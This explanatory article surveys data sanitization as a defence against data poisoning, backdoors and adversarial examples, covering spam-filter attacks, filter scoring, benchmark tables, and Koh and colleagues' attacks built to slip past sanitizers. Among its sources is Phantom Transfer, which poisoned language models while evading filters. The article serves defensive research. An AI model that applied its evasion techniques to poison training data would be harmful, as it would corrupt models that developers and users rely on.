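# Does data sanitization work as a general defence against adversarial noise?

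## Adversarial noise and data sanitization

In machine learning, data sanitization means removing or rewriting suspect data before a model uses it. It is a defence against adversarial noise. An attacker chooses this noise to make a model fail, whereas other errors arise by chance, for example from a faulty sensor or careless labelling. Computer-security researchers introduced data sanitization in the 2000s to protect intrusion detectors and spam filters, and others have since applied it to image classifiers and language models. It has stopped many attacks in particular experiments, but whether it also works for attacks, models and kinds of data it was not tuned for is an open question.

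Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, programs that take an input such as an e-mail or a photograph and return a label such as "spam" or "stop sign". A classifier learns from training data, a collection of examples that usually come with the right labels. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimise the loss, which measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. Test data are the new inputs that the finished model has to label, either in real use or in an experiment with examples held back from training. Many learning methods assume that training data and test data come from the same source in the same proportions. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker who controls some of either can easily break that assumption.

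### Where the noise enters

Data poisoning is adversarial noise in training data. An attacker can add examples, alter existing ones or change their labels. Attackers can reach training data because developers collect so much of it from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Data Security for Machine Learning*, contrast this with ordinary computer security, which isolates systems from the outside world. Large data sets are built from anonymous, unverified material on the web, so an attacker may only need to post a corrupted file and wait for a bot to collect it.

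An indiscriminate attack is poisoning that aims to raise the model's error on all inputs. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated one against SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from past mail which words go with spam. Their "dictionary attack" consists of spam messages full of ordinary vocabulary. After training on them, the filter counts ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to remove legitimate mail from the inbox. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack adds, because the messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

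A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on particular inputs without affecting the others. The same paper gives the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's company, products and staff, and the filter learns to treat those names as suspicious. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen messages, using 300 attack e-mails against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

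A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or a phrase. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, gives the example of a street-sign classifier that works well in most circumstances but labels any stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed limit. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, stays high in such an attack, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted.

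Checking labels by hand does not rule out poisoning, because in a clean-label attack every altered example still carries its correct label. Barreno and colleagues give a toy case in which a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words, so a filter that looks at words one at a time treats them as the same message. The harmless one goes into the training set correctly labelled "legitimate", and the filter learns to let the spam through. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on images in which the changes are too faint to notice, so the poisoned picture still visibly matches its label. Clean-label attacks overlap with the other categories. For example, the dictionary messages used against SpamBayes were correctly labelled as spam.

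Noise can also enter after training. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might shift the pixel values in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts no person would notice, causing the classifier to label it as a speed limit. The attacker needs no access to the training data, which *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes part of its definition. Because this attack leaves no poison in the training set to remove, a sanitizer usually works on the input itself, either rejecting it or purifying it, which means rewriting it to remove the noise.

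### The first sanitizers

The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, according to NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, and targeted a program that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic. *Data Sanitization* (2007), a workshop paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, proposed a sanitizer for anomaly detectors on computer networks. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when a packet departs from it. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal and will miss it from then on. Nobody can label millions of packets by hand, so the cleaning has to be automatic.

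The fuller account came a year later from Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008). They cut 300 hours of real traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, a "micro-model", on each slice. Every micro-model then labelled every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic, with 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. The score of packet $P_j$ is the weighted average of its labels $L_{j,i}$ over the $N$ micro-models:

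$$\text{score}(P_j)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_{j,i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of micro-model $i$ (either equal for all, or the number of packets in its slice) and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The system discards packets that score above a threshold $V$ and trains the final detector on the rest. The method assumes that any one attack is short and so contaminates only a few slices. With equal weights, the share of contaminated micro-models must stay below $1-V$, which is 65% at $V=0.35$.

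On one web server's traffic, a detector called Anagram caught none of the 99 attack packets without sanitization and all of them with it, while its false alarms rose only from 0.07% to 0.10% of packets. A second detector, Payl, went from catching 0% to 77%, but its false alarms rose from 0.84% to 6.64%. These results reflect good settings, because Cretu and colleagues reported the range of $V$ that gave the best detection. They also tested what happens when their assumption fails, by putting the same attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate then fell to between 29% and 38% on the three servers they studied.

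To fix this, they had several sites exchange models of the traffic each had flagged as abnormal, so that a site whose data were saturated with an attack could use models from a site whose data were not. This restored detection to 100% in their tests, but it relies on the attacker not hitting all the sites at once.

The 2007 paper had already noted that any such method removes rare but legitimate events along with the attacks. The usual measure of this loss is the filter's false positive rate, the share of clean examples it wrongly flags.

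For spam, Nelson and colleagues proposed a different test in 2008, called "reject on negative impact", or RONI, which judges a message by its effect on the filter rather than its appearance. The defender draws a small training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, trains the filter once with the suspect message and once without it, and counts how many more validation messages the filter misclassifies with it. After five such trials, the defender averages the counts and discards the message if the average is large. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate e-mails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught all the attack messages and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

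The same rule could not tell focused-attack messages from harmless ones. Those messages harm the classification of only one future e-mail, which is not in the validation set, so their measured impact is small. The experiment was preliminary and small, but the reason for the failure does not depend on scale, since RONI can only detect harm to the kinds of mail that the defender thinks to test.

Surveys classify RONI differently. NIST lists it under training data sanitization, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* puts it under robust training, which changes the learning procedure so that bad examples have less influence. One example of robust training is to train several models and have them vote on each prediction, which leaves the data set unchanged. RONI deletes messages before the final model trains, so it is sanitization under the definition used here.

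Outside machine learning, "sanitization" has an older, separate meaning. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines media sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a storage device infeasible for a given level of effort. This is secure erasure, used for example before selling a hard disk, and is unrelated to whether the data would mislead a model.

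By 2010 the field had a general framework for these contests. Barreno and colleagues described them as a game in which the attacker selects or alters data and the defender selects a training procedure. They assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often part of the training set, because security research should err towards overestimating attackers. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, so testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak test. Experiments cover only the attacks that somebody has tried, whereas a certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as 3% of the training set, can do more than a stated amount of harm.

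### How a filter works

A filter is a sanitizer that scores how suspicious each example is and discards the most suspicious ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a form shared by a wide range of filters. Each example is a pair $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the input (such as how often each word occurs in an e-mail) and $y$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The defender proceeds as follows.

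1. Fit an anomaly detector to the whole data set $\mathcal{D}$, clean and poisoned examples together. This yields the detector's parameters $\beta$, for instance the average of each class.
2. Give every example a suspicion score $s_\beta(x,y)$.
3. Set a threshold $\tau_y$ for each class, typically at the level that cuts off a chosen share of the examples, such as the most suspicious 5%.
4. Discard every example that scores at or above its threshold.
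5. Train the model on the rest.

The filter's feasible set, $\mathcal{F}_\beta=\{(x,y): s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\}$, contains every possible example that the filter would let through, including ones that nobody has written yet. An attacker must choose examples from this set to get past the filter.

The procedure assumes that poison resembling the clean data would hardly change what the model learns. An effective attacker would therefore need poison that differs from the clean data, and an anomaly detector measures such differences. But the defender has no clean reference set, so they must fit the detector on data that includes the poison it is supposed to find. The threshold also removes a fixed share of the data, so some clean examples will be lost. With 1,000 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones, a 5% cut removes about 51, of which at least 21 are clean even if the filter finds all the poison.

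Filters differ mainly in how they score examples. Koh and colleagues chose five filters to cover the common approaches, then built attacks that evade them. Below, $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$, the average of all examples with that label.

- **Distance to the class centre:** $s(x,y)=\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance. All directions count equally.
- **Distance along the line between the centres:** $s(x,y)=\left|(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})^{\top}(x-\mu_y)\right|$. This "slab" score counts only displacement in the direction that separates the classes. Suppose the centres are at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$. A member of the first class at $(0,50)$ is 50 away from its centre, but its slab score is zero.
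- **Training loss:** $s(x,y)=\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)$, where $\hat\theta$ are the parameters of a model trained on all of $\mathcal{D}$ without any filtering. An example scores high if that model fits it badly. For the support vector machine, the linear classifier that Koh and colleagues mainly study, the loss is $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^{\top}x)$. If the model's output $\theta^{\top}x$ is 3, the loss is 0 for an example labelled $+1$ and 4 for one labelled $-1$.
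- **Distance from a low-rank subspace:** $s(x,y)=\lVert (I-UU^{\top})x\rVert_2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions that account for most of the data (the top right singular vectors of the data matrix). If three-dimensional data lie almost flat on a table top, the score is the height above the table.
- **Distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour:** $s(x,y)$ is the distance from $x$ to the $k$-th closest other example, with $k=5$ in their experiments. Isolated examples score high.

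The last two formulas do not use the label $y$, so they can miss an ordinary input with a false label. The centre and loss scores have some chance of catching it.

A case with a single class and one number per example illustrates the procedure. The clean values are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and their centre is 10. An attacker adds 30. The defender does not know which value the attacker added, so they compute the centre of all six, which is 80/6, or about 13.3.

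| Value | Distance to the centre (13.3) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.3 |
| 30 (poison) | 16.7 |

The poison has raised the centre by a third, past every clean value, but the poison is still by far the most distant point. Discarding the farthest example removes it and returns the centre to 10. The neighbour score also singles out the poison. With $k=2$, the poison is 19 away from its second-nearest neighbour, while no clean value is more than 2 away from its own.

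The result depends on how many examples the defender drops. If the defender drops two of the six, they remove 8 along with the poison, because the shifted centre has made 8 the most distant clean value. The centre of the remaining four is 10.5. Without an attack, a rule that always discards the farthest example would have removed 8 or 12.

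## What a general defence would be, and the argument that sanitization is one

RONI, the 2008 sanitizer for spam filters, stopped dictionary attacks but not focused ones, so whether it works depends on which attacks are considered. The same is true of later sanitizers. A definition of a general defence therefore has to state what counts as success, against which attacks and in which settings.

For a defence to succeed, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, require that the attack fails, that the model stays about as accurate as one trained on the original clean data, and that the defender discards few examples. Without the last two conditions, deleting nearly all the training data would count as success, even though it would ruin the model. When they compared defences against backdoors, only one other defence achieved a much lower attack success rate than their own filter, and it discarded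 so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

Suppose the defender sets limits in advance on the attack success rate (or, for an indiscriminate attack, the added error), the loss of clean accuracy and the share of data discarded. A sanitizer $D$ works against an attack $a$ in a setting $s$ if all three stay within their limits. The setting includes the data, the model, the training method and the scale. $D$ is general over a class of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and a class of settings $\mathcal{S}$ if

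$$\exists D\;\;\forall a\in\mathcal{A}\;\;\forall s\in\mathcal{S}:\; D \text{ works against } a \text{ in } s.$$

Sanitization is a general defence if one sanitizer works against every attack in a given class, in every setting in a given class. Generality is a matter of degree, since the classes can be narrow or wide. They must always limit the attacker's budget, because no filter can repair a data set if the attacker wrote all of it.

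### Kinds of generality

A filter transfers across attacks if it also stops attacks that nobody tuned it on. Success against a hard attack does not guarantee success against an easy one. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports new experiments. In those experiments, BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoors, had a 93.8% success rate against one clustering filter.

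Transfer across model architectures and training methods matters because developers train many models on the same data. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) adapted other researchers' detectors from ordinary training on labelled images to self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from unlabelled images. Each detector then found less than 26% of the poison on average.

Filters may also fail to transfer between data sets or domains, such as from photographs to text. Of the 160 defences that Abad and colleagues classified, only 20 could handle more than one kind of data. Filtering has had successes outside images, though. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter for spoken commands that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean recordings.

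Scale includes both the size of the data set and the amount of poison in it. Pan and colleagues tested a detector called Confusion Training on 50,000 small photographs, some of them poisoned with a faint overlaid pattern. It missed 33 of 2,500 poisoned images when 5% of the set was poisoned, and 3,659 of 10,000 when 20% was.

A defence that works against many known attacks may still fail against adaptive attackers, who design new attacks to get past it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for pictures with captions that did well on 19 attack configurations but missed some adaptive attacks in the paper's stress tests.

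### "Some filter works" and "one filter works"

"For every attack some filter works" ($\forall a\,\exists D$) is a much weaker claim than "one filter works for every attack" ($\exists D\,\forall a$). The weaker claim lets the defender choose a filter after learning what the attack is, but in practice the defender usually has to choose first.

Results from Pan and colleagues illustrate both claims. They planted seven backdoors, one at a time, in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then applied their own detector, ASSET, and seven older ones. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering for ASSET and three of the older detectors.

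| Attack | No defence | Confusion Training | SPECTRE | Beatrix | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.5% | 3.4% | 34.8% | 55.6% | 2.7% |
| Blended | 94.9% | 31.3% | 6.6% | 94.9% | 0.4% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| ISSBA | 92.6% | 1.1% | 14.0% | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Label Consistent | 100% | 0.4% | 100% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 76.7% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
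| Narcissus | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 9.7% |

Pan and colleagues count a rate below 20% as a successful defence. By that standard, Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, was the only attack that no older detector stopped. But no single older detector stopped all six of the other attacks. Confusion Training came closest but failed on Blended.

ASSET stopped all seven attacks, so it is an example of one filter working against every attack on a list. It trains a detector to have low loss on a small set of clean images while having high loss on the suspect data. The two effects roughly cancel for clean images, which leaves the poisoned ones with high loss. The method requires clean images, 1,000 in these tests.

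A defender could also run several filters and delete whatever any of them flags. Together, Confusion Training and SPECTRE would still miss Narcissus but should stop the other six attacks. They would also delete more clean data than either would alone. On WaNet, the two detectors wrongly flagged 2.6% and 16.6% of the clean images, so using both could delete up to 19% of them.

Sometimes the defender moves second, and the weaker claim is then enough. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied tools that let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition models trained on the pictures fail to recognise them. Here the "attacker" is a person protecting their privacy and the "defender" is the company collecting the pictures. Once the company has a picture, its owner can't change the alteration, which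 has to work against every later model, so the company can wait for a model that it doesn't fool. Fawkes, one such tool, came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a model released the following March. With adversarial examples, the attacker has the advantage, because the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds. The defender's advantage also shrinks when the defender needs fresh data, as the operator of a spam filter does, because attackers can design new poison to get past the latest filter.

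Even the weaker claim is in doubt for some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned training text so that language models came to favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, although the text never mentioned it. They then told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. After training on the remainder, GPT-4.1 still named the target as its favourite in 22% to 66% of answers, depending on the target, compared with almost none after clean training. Since every example was poisoned, deleting everything would have stopped the attack, but the definition above rules out a defence that discards all the data.

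### Averages, worst cases and proofs

Averaged over the seven attacks in the table, Confusion Training leaves an attack success rate of 19.9%, just under the 20% limit. Its worst case is 100%, against Narcissus. An average is useful for chance errors, because their mix doesn't depend on the defence. But an attacker who had seen these results would use Narcissus every time, so the worst case is more relevant for security.

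Even the worst measured result doesn't cover untried attacks, so *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) aims for a certificate instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) contrasts certified guarantees with traditional defences, which are often specific to an attack or a model. A certificate can be general across attacks but still apply to only one type of model or a very small budget.

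### The four premises

The case for filtering as a general defence needs four premises.

1. Training examples that do damage differ from clean ones.
2. The difference shows in a score that the defender can compute without knowing the attack.
3. Acting on that score removes the damage at a tolerable cost.
4. A score and threshold chosen in one setting keep working in another.

Purification needs a modified version of the argument, because a defender who rewrites every example doesn't have to find the poison. Instead, the rewriting must destroy whatever causes the damage and keep what the model needs to learn.

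**Poisoned data must differ from clean data to do damage.** Filters already rely on this assumption, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* makes it too. The assumption is hard to dispute for a data set as a whole, since more data of the same kind should produce much the same model. But a filter discards individual examples, and each poisoned example might look normal even if the group does not. Li and colleagues make their argument for TraceGuard at the level of the group. They argue that a small amount of poison has to influence training collectively, and that this influence depends on how often a pattern recurs and whether the examples carrying it push the model in the same direction.

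The premise also doesn't require every poisoned example to be unusual. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, examined 500 poisoned images from a targeted attack and found that only 8% were responsible for its success when the model was trained from scratch. A filter could therefore stop the attack by removing those 40 images and leaving the rest. Findings like this narrow the premise to the claim that certain examples, or groups of examples, are unusual. An attack would refute the premise if it did damage with examples that could all pass for clean, both individually and as a group.

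In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a large image collection, leaving the correct labels in place. The trained model then tended to classify images containing hats as cats. Hats also appear naturally in photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature. Every score used to detect poisoned data therefore relies on some assumption, for instance that the trigger is small or that poison hurts accuracy on clean data, and an attacker can try to violate it.

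The best reply is to choose an assumption that the attacker can't violate without weakening the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one whose examples change the model's output most. If it isn't, some other feature would make a better trigger. TraceGuard focuses on collective influence for a similar reason, although Li and colleagues treat the link between that influence and their scores as a prediction to test.

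A score can also separate poison from clean data but rate the poison as less suspicious. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a common text filter that discards examples with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a text. On a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 233 for clean examples and 59 for poisoned ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter caught none of the poison. A defender who knew to look for unusually predictable text could have caught much of it, so this result only narrows the premise. The difference was visible, but using it required knowledge of the attack. The premise would be false if no such score could reveal some effective attacks. Phantom Transfer is the nearest candidate, since it survived 11 defences, some of which used inside knowledge.

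Many detectors compare suspect data with a trusted clean set, so the defender does not need to know the attack. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. Checking the set by eye helps little, since professional annotators missed over 86% of the relevant kind of poison. If a detector needs trusted data, the premise applies only to defenders who can get it.

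**Removal stops the damage without discarding too much clean data.** This premise requires more than a high detection rate. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, SPECTRE removed 96.9% of the BadNets poison, yet the attack still succeeded 34.8% of the time. They found that a little over 30 poisoned images among 50,000 could keep the success rate above 30%, so if an attacker plants 2,500, a filter has to catch nearly 99% of them. The premise fails for a given score if every threshold leaves too much poison or discards too much clean data. If a filter stops the attack but also discards some clean data, the premise may hold only for some datasets. Losing 5% of the data may hardly matter for a huge web crawl but could matter a great deal for records of a rare disease.

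The argument assumes that a filter's score and threshold transfer from one data set to another. Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences, some of them filters, at their published default settings. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, only Meta-Sift held attack success to about 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. They acknowledge that the default settings probably understate what several defences could do. If a defender can restore protection by retuning a filter on the data at hand, its score has transferred and only its threshold has not. ASSET and TraceGuard already set their thresholds by applying a fixed rule to each data set. If retuning requires examples of the attack the defender fears, the premise is false for that filter.

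### Reasons for hope

Filtering happens before training. Draganov and colleagues, whose own attack gets past filters, note that defences at this stage can avoid an expensive training run on poisoned data. A developer can also reuse the cleaned data for any number of models. TraceGuard computes its scores with publicly available networks, without training the model it protects. The data it cleans can therefore be used to train a model that doesn't exist yet, though the protection would still need to be tested on that model.

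Filters often stop attacks whose designers paid no attention to defences. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters they studied, but the attacks they designed with filters in mind got through. Two of the filters that failed against Phantom Transfer removed every poisoned example of an older backdoor that inserts the nonsense word "BadMagick". In the broadest recent success, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data across 19 configurations. It needed no information about the attack or the amount of poison. Models trained on the remaining data scored at most 1% on the attack measure in 13 of the 19 configurations.

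An attacker can, however, get past a filter without knowing which one is in use. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number. Its attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and accounts for the general risk of detection when designing the poison. The same method got past several defences. The hopeful results therefore apply mainly to attackers who ignore detection.

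### General and useful

A defence that is not general can still be worth using. The filter proposed by Han and colleagues needs a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned, so a defender who has never found any poison cannot use it. It is valuable to a defender who has found some, perhaps after an incident. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test with a targeted attack, held attack success to 5% or less and discarded under 2% of the training data.

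Filtering can also make attacks harder. To get past a filter, attackers may have to learn about the defence, control more of the data or settle for a weaker effect, and some will give up. Abad and colleagues point out that specialised defences are often more reliable in industry than very general ones, and they recommend combining the two.

Whether such a layer is worth having depends on how likely the attacks it stops are, how much harm they would do, and what drawbacks the filter has when there is no attack. TraceGuard removed examples unnecessarily from data sets that contained no poison, so a developer who is never attacked would still lose clean examples every time they train.

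## Must harmful training examples look unusual?

Koh and colleagues (2018; journal version 2022) tested the first premise, that damaging examples differ from clean ones, by searching for the most damaging poisoned data that five common filters would let through.

### The attacker's problem

They describe poisoning as a game. The attacker sees the clean training set $\mathcal{D}_c$ and the test set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$, and knows how the defender trains. They add a poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_p$ whose size is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean set. The defender sees the mixture but not the test set, and doesn't know which examples are poisoned. They filter the mixture and train a model with parameters $\hat\theta$ on what is left. The defender wants a low test error and the attacker wants a high one, so the attacker's problem is

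$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\; L_{0\text{-}1}(\hat\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\mathcal{D}_p|=\epsilon\,|\mathcal{D}_c|\;\text{ and }\;\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}_\beta,$$

where $L_{0\text{-}1}$ is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong and $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ is the filter's feasible set.

Solving this exactly is hard because one optimisation sits inside another. The poison affects the test error only through training, so the attacker cannot evaluate a candidate without working out what model it would produce. The feasible set also changes with the poison, because the defender fits the filter to data that include it. Koh and colleagues simplify the problem by replacing the error count with a smoother loss and by assuming that the filter discards no clean examples. This assumption favours the defender, because a real attacker might also try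 to make the filter discard useful clean data.

They then solve the simplified problem approximately in three ways. The "influence" attack estimates how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the trained model, and improves the poison in small steps. The "KKT" attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions in optimisation, starts from a bad model and searches for poison that would make training produce it. The "min-max" attack substitutes training loss for test loss, so that the attacker tries to raise the same quantity the defender tries to lower. All three replace the nested problem with an easier one, confine the poison to a feasible set and concentrate it in a few places. None is guaranteed to find the worst possible attack, so the damage they cause is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

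Koh and colleagues proved that, for some models, concentrating the poison in copies of a few examples does not weaken it. The result applies when the defender trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression (another standard linear classifier) and the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. Copies of just two distinct examples, one per class, can then produce any model that a more varied set of poison could, with no more poison in total. The proof allows fractional copies, which an attacker can only approximate. Four of the five filters have convex feasible sets, and the fifth, the nearest-neighbour filter, is easy to evade with copies.

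### Results against the five filters

In the experiments, the attacker added 3% poison and the defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran the same poison separately against each of the five filters described earlier (centre distance, slab score, training loss, low-rank subspace and nearest neighbours). They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially against all five. The table shows the error against whichever filter did best.

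| Data set | Task | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate e-mail | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs or fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s or 7s | 0.7% | little change |

On Enron's 1,035 test e-mails, this means about 245 mistakes instead of about 30. Even 1% poison raised the error from 3% to 13%. The min-max attack produced the Enron and IMDB figures, and the influence attack produced the other two. Computing time was not much of an obstacle either. The KKT attack needed 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach 17% error on Enron, while the min-max attack needed 28 minutes and the influence attack almost five hours.

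The damage varied widely between data sets. The filters protected the digits well, for reasons given in the next section, but none of the five protected all four data sets, as a general defence would have to.

Earlier attacks were much less effective against the same filters. One that could only flip labels raised the Enron error by 2 points, although it was tested only against the centre-distance filter. An older version of the min-max attack, which Koh and colleagues had already strengthened in two ways, raised the error to 10.0% against the training-loss filter. This is still more than three times the clean error, so the filter weakened the attack but did not stop it.

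The five filters also differed in how much they helped. The centre-distance filter was essential, because without some limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab and training-loss filters each cut the error by a few percentage points on Enron. Removing the subspace and nearest-neighbour filters would have made no difference to the attacker.

### Why the filters fail

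Koh and colleagues sort the filters roughly into two groups. Detectors in one group are so sensitive to the data that a handful of examples can change what counts as normal, so clusters of poisoned examples defeat them. The earlier one-number example, with clean values of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, shows how. A single poisoned value of 30 was easy to find, but suppose the attacker adds two.

| Value | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to the centre (15.7) |
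|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 30 (poison) | 0 | 14.3 |
| 30 (poison) | 0 | 14.3 |

Each poisoned value now has a neighbour at distance 0, so a nearest-neighbour filter rates the poisoned values as the least suspicious. If it discards two values, both are clean, and the centre of the rest lies between 17.4 and 18.6. The true centre is 10, and the defender would have been closer to it without the filter. The centre-distance filter still catches both poisoned values.

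Using the second-nearest neighbour would expose this pair, because each 30 is 18 away from the closest clean value. A third copy would hide them again. The filter in the Enron experiment used the fifth-nearest neighbour, but 3% of the training set is 124 e-mails, more than enough to form clusters. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, since the attacker can vary the copies slightly. Values of 29.9 and 30.1 would be 0.2 apart, much closer than any two clean values.

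Clustering also helps harmful examples evade the subspace and training-loss filters. A group of similar examples can shift the subspace towards itself, and fitting the group reduces a model's training loss more than fitting one stray example.

The other detectors, the centre-distance and slab filters, are coarser. They summarise each class by its average, which 3% poison can hardly move if the filter removes extreme values. Clustering the poisoned examples therefore does little against these filters, but they accept everything inside a wide boundary. For example, suppose each clean example has 100 features, each either 1 above or 1 below the class average. All clean examples are then $\sqrt{100}=10$ away from the centre. A poisoned example that matches the average on 99 features and exceeds it by 10 on the last is also 10 away, so it gets the same score. If the attacker adds 3% of such examples,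 the average of that last feature rises by about 0.29, ten times as much as if the poison had stayed within the clean range.

A filter that checked each feature separately would flag the value of 10 but miss a poisoned example that is 1 above average on all 100 features, because each value is ordinary and only the combination is rare. With 10,000 features, the factor of ten in the example becomes a hundred. Koh and colleagues point to a matching result in statistics, where the error of many traditional methods for resisting outliers grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

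More sophisticated detectors would probably not be enough to stop an attacker. For many natural distributions, including the multivariate normal, an attacker could substantially skew the training data's averages and other statistics even if the defender had a perfect model of the clean data.

The poison can still be distinguished from clean data, because more than a hundred nearly identical e-mails are odd as a group even if each one passes. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the poison. Harmful examples therefore don't have to look unusual individually under these five scores, but they may still have to look unusual as a group.

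### Low loss and regularisation

Poisoned examples can have a low training loss even when they contradict the clean data. The model behind the training-loss filter has trained on the poison too, so if the attack has worked, it gives the poison a low loss. The KKT and min-max attacks exploit this by requiring the poison to have a low loss under the bad model they aim for. This requirement accounts for much of the difference between the older min-max attack, which causes 10.0% error on Enron, and the new one, which causes 23.7%.

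Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, is another possible defence because it limits how much any single example can change the model. Koh and colleagues varied its strength from a tenth to ten times the level the attacker expected. With the centre-distance filter in place, stronger regularisation generally raised the test error. A heavily penalised model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it can fit the clean data badly. Weak regularisation reduced the error from the influence attack to under 10%, but the min-max attack still caused 22% error.

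Stronger regularisation can weaken one defence, but it sometimes made the training-loss filter more effective. It produced a different model from the one the attacker had planned for, so some of the poison had a high enough loss for the filter to catch it.

### What the attacker has to know

Koh and colleagues assume that attackers know a great deal, including the test set. They argue that a defender should prepare for the worst, and that an attacker who wants particular predictions to be wrong has chosen the test set and so knows it. The second argument doesn't cover their own experiments, which use indiscriminate attacks. An indiscriminate attacker, such as a spammer who wants to ruin a filter for everyone, cannot see the e-mail the filter will later classify.

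Later work suggests that an attacker can use similar data in place of the test set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, gave the attacker the training data and the design of the model but no test data. With no filter in place, their attack and the min-max attack each lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by 2.79 percentage points. This is limited evidence, since neither attack did much harm in this case.

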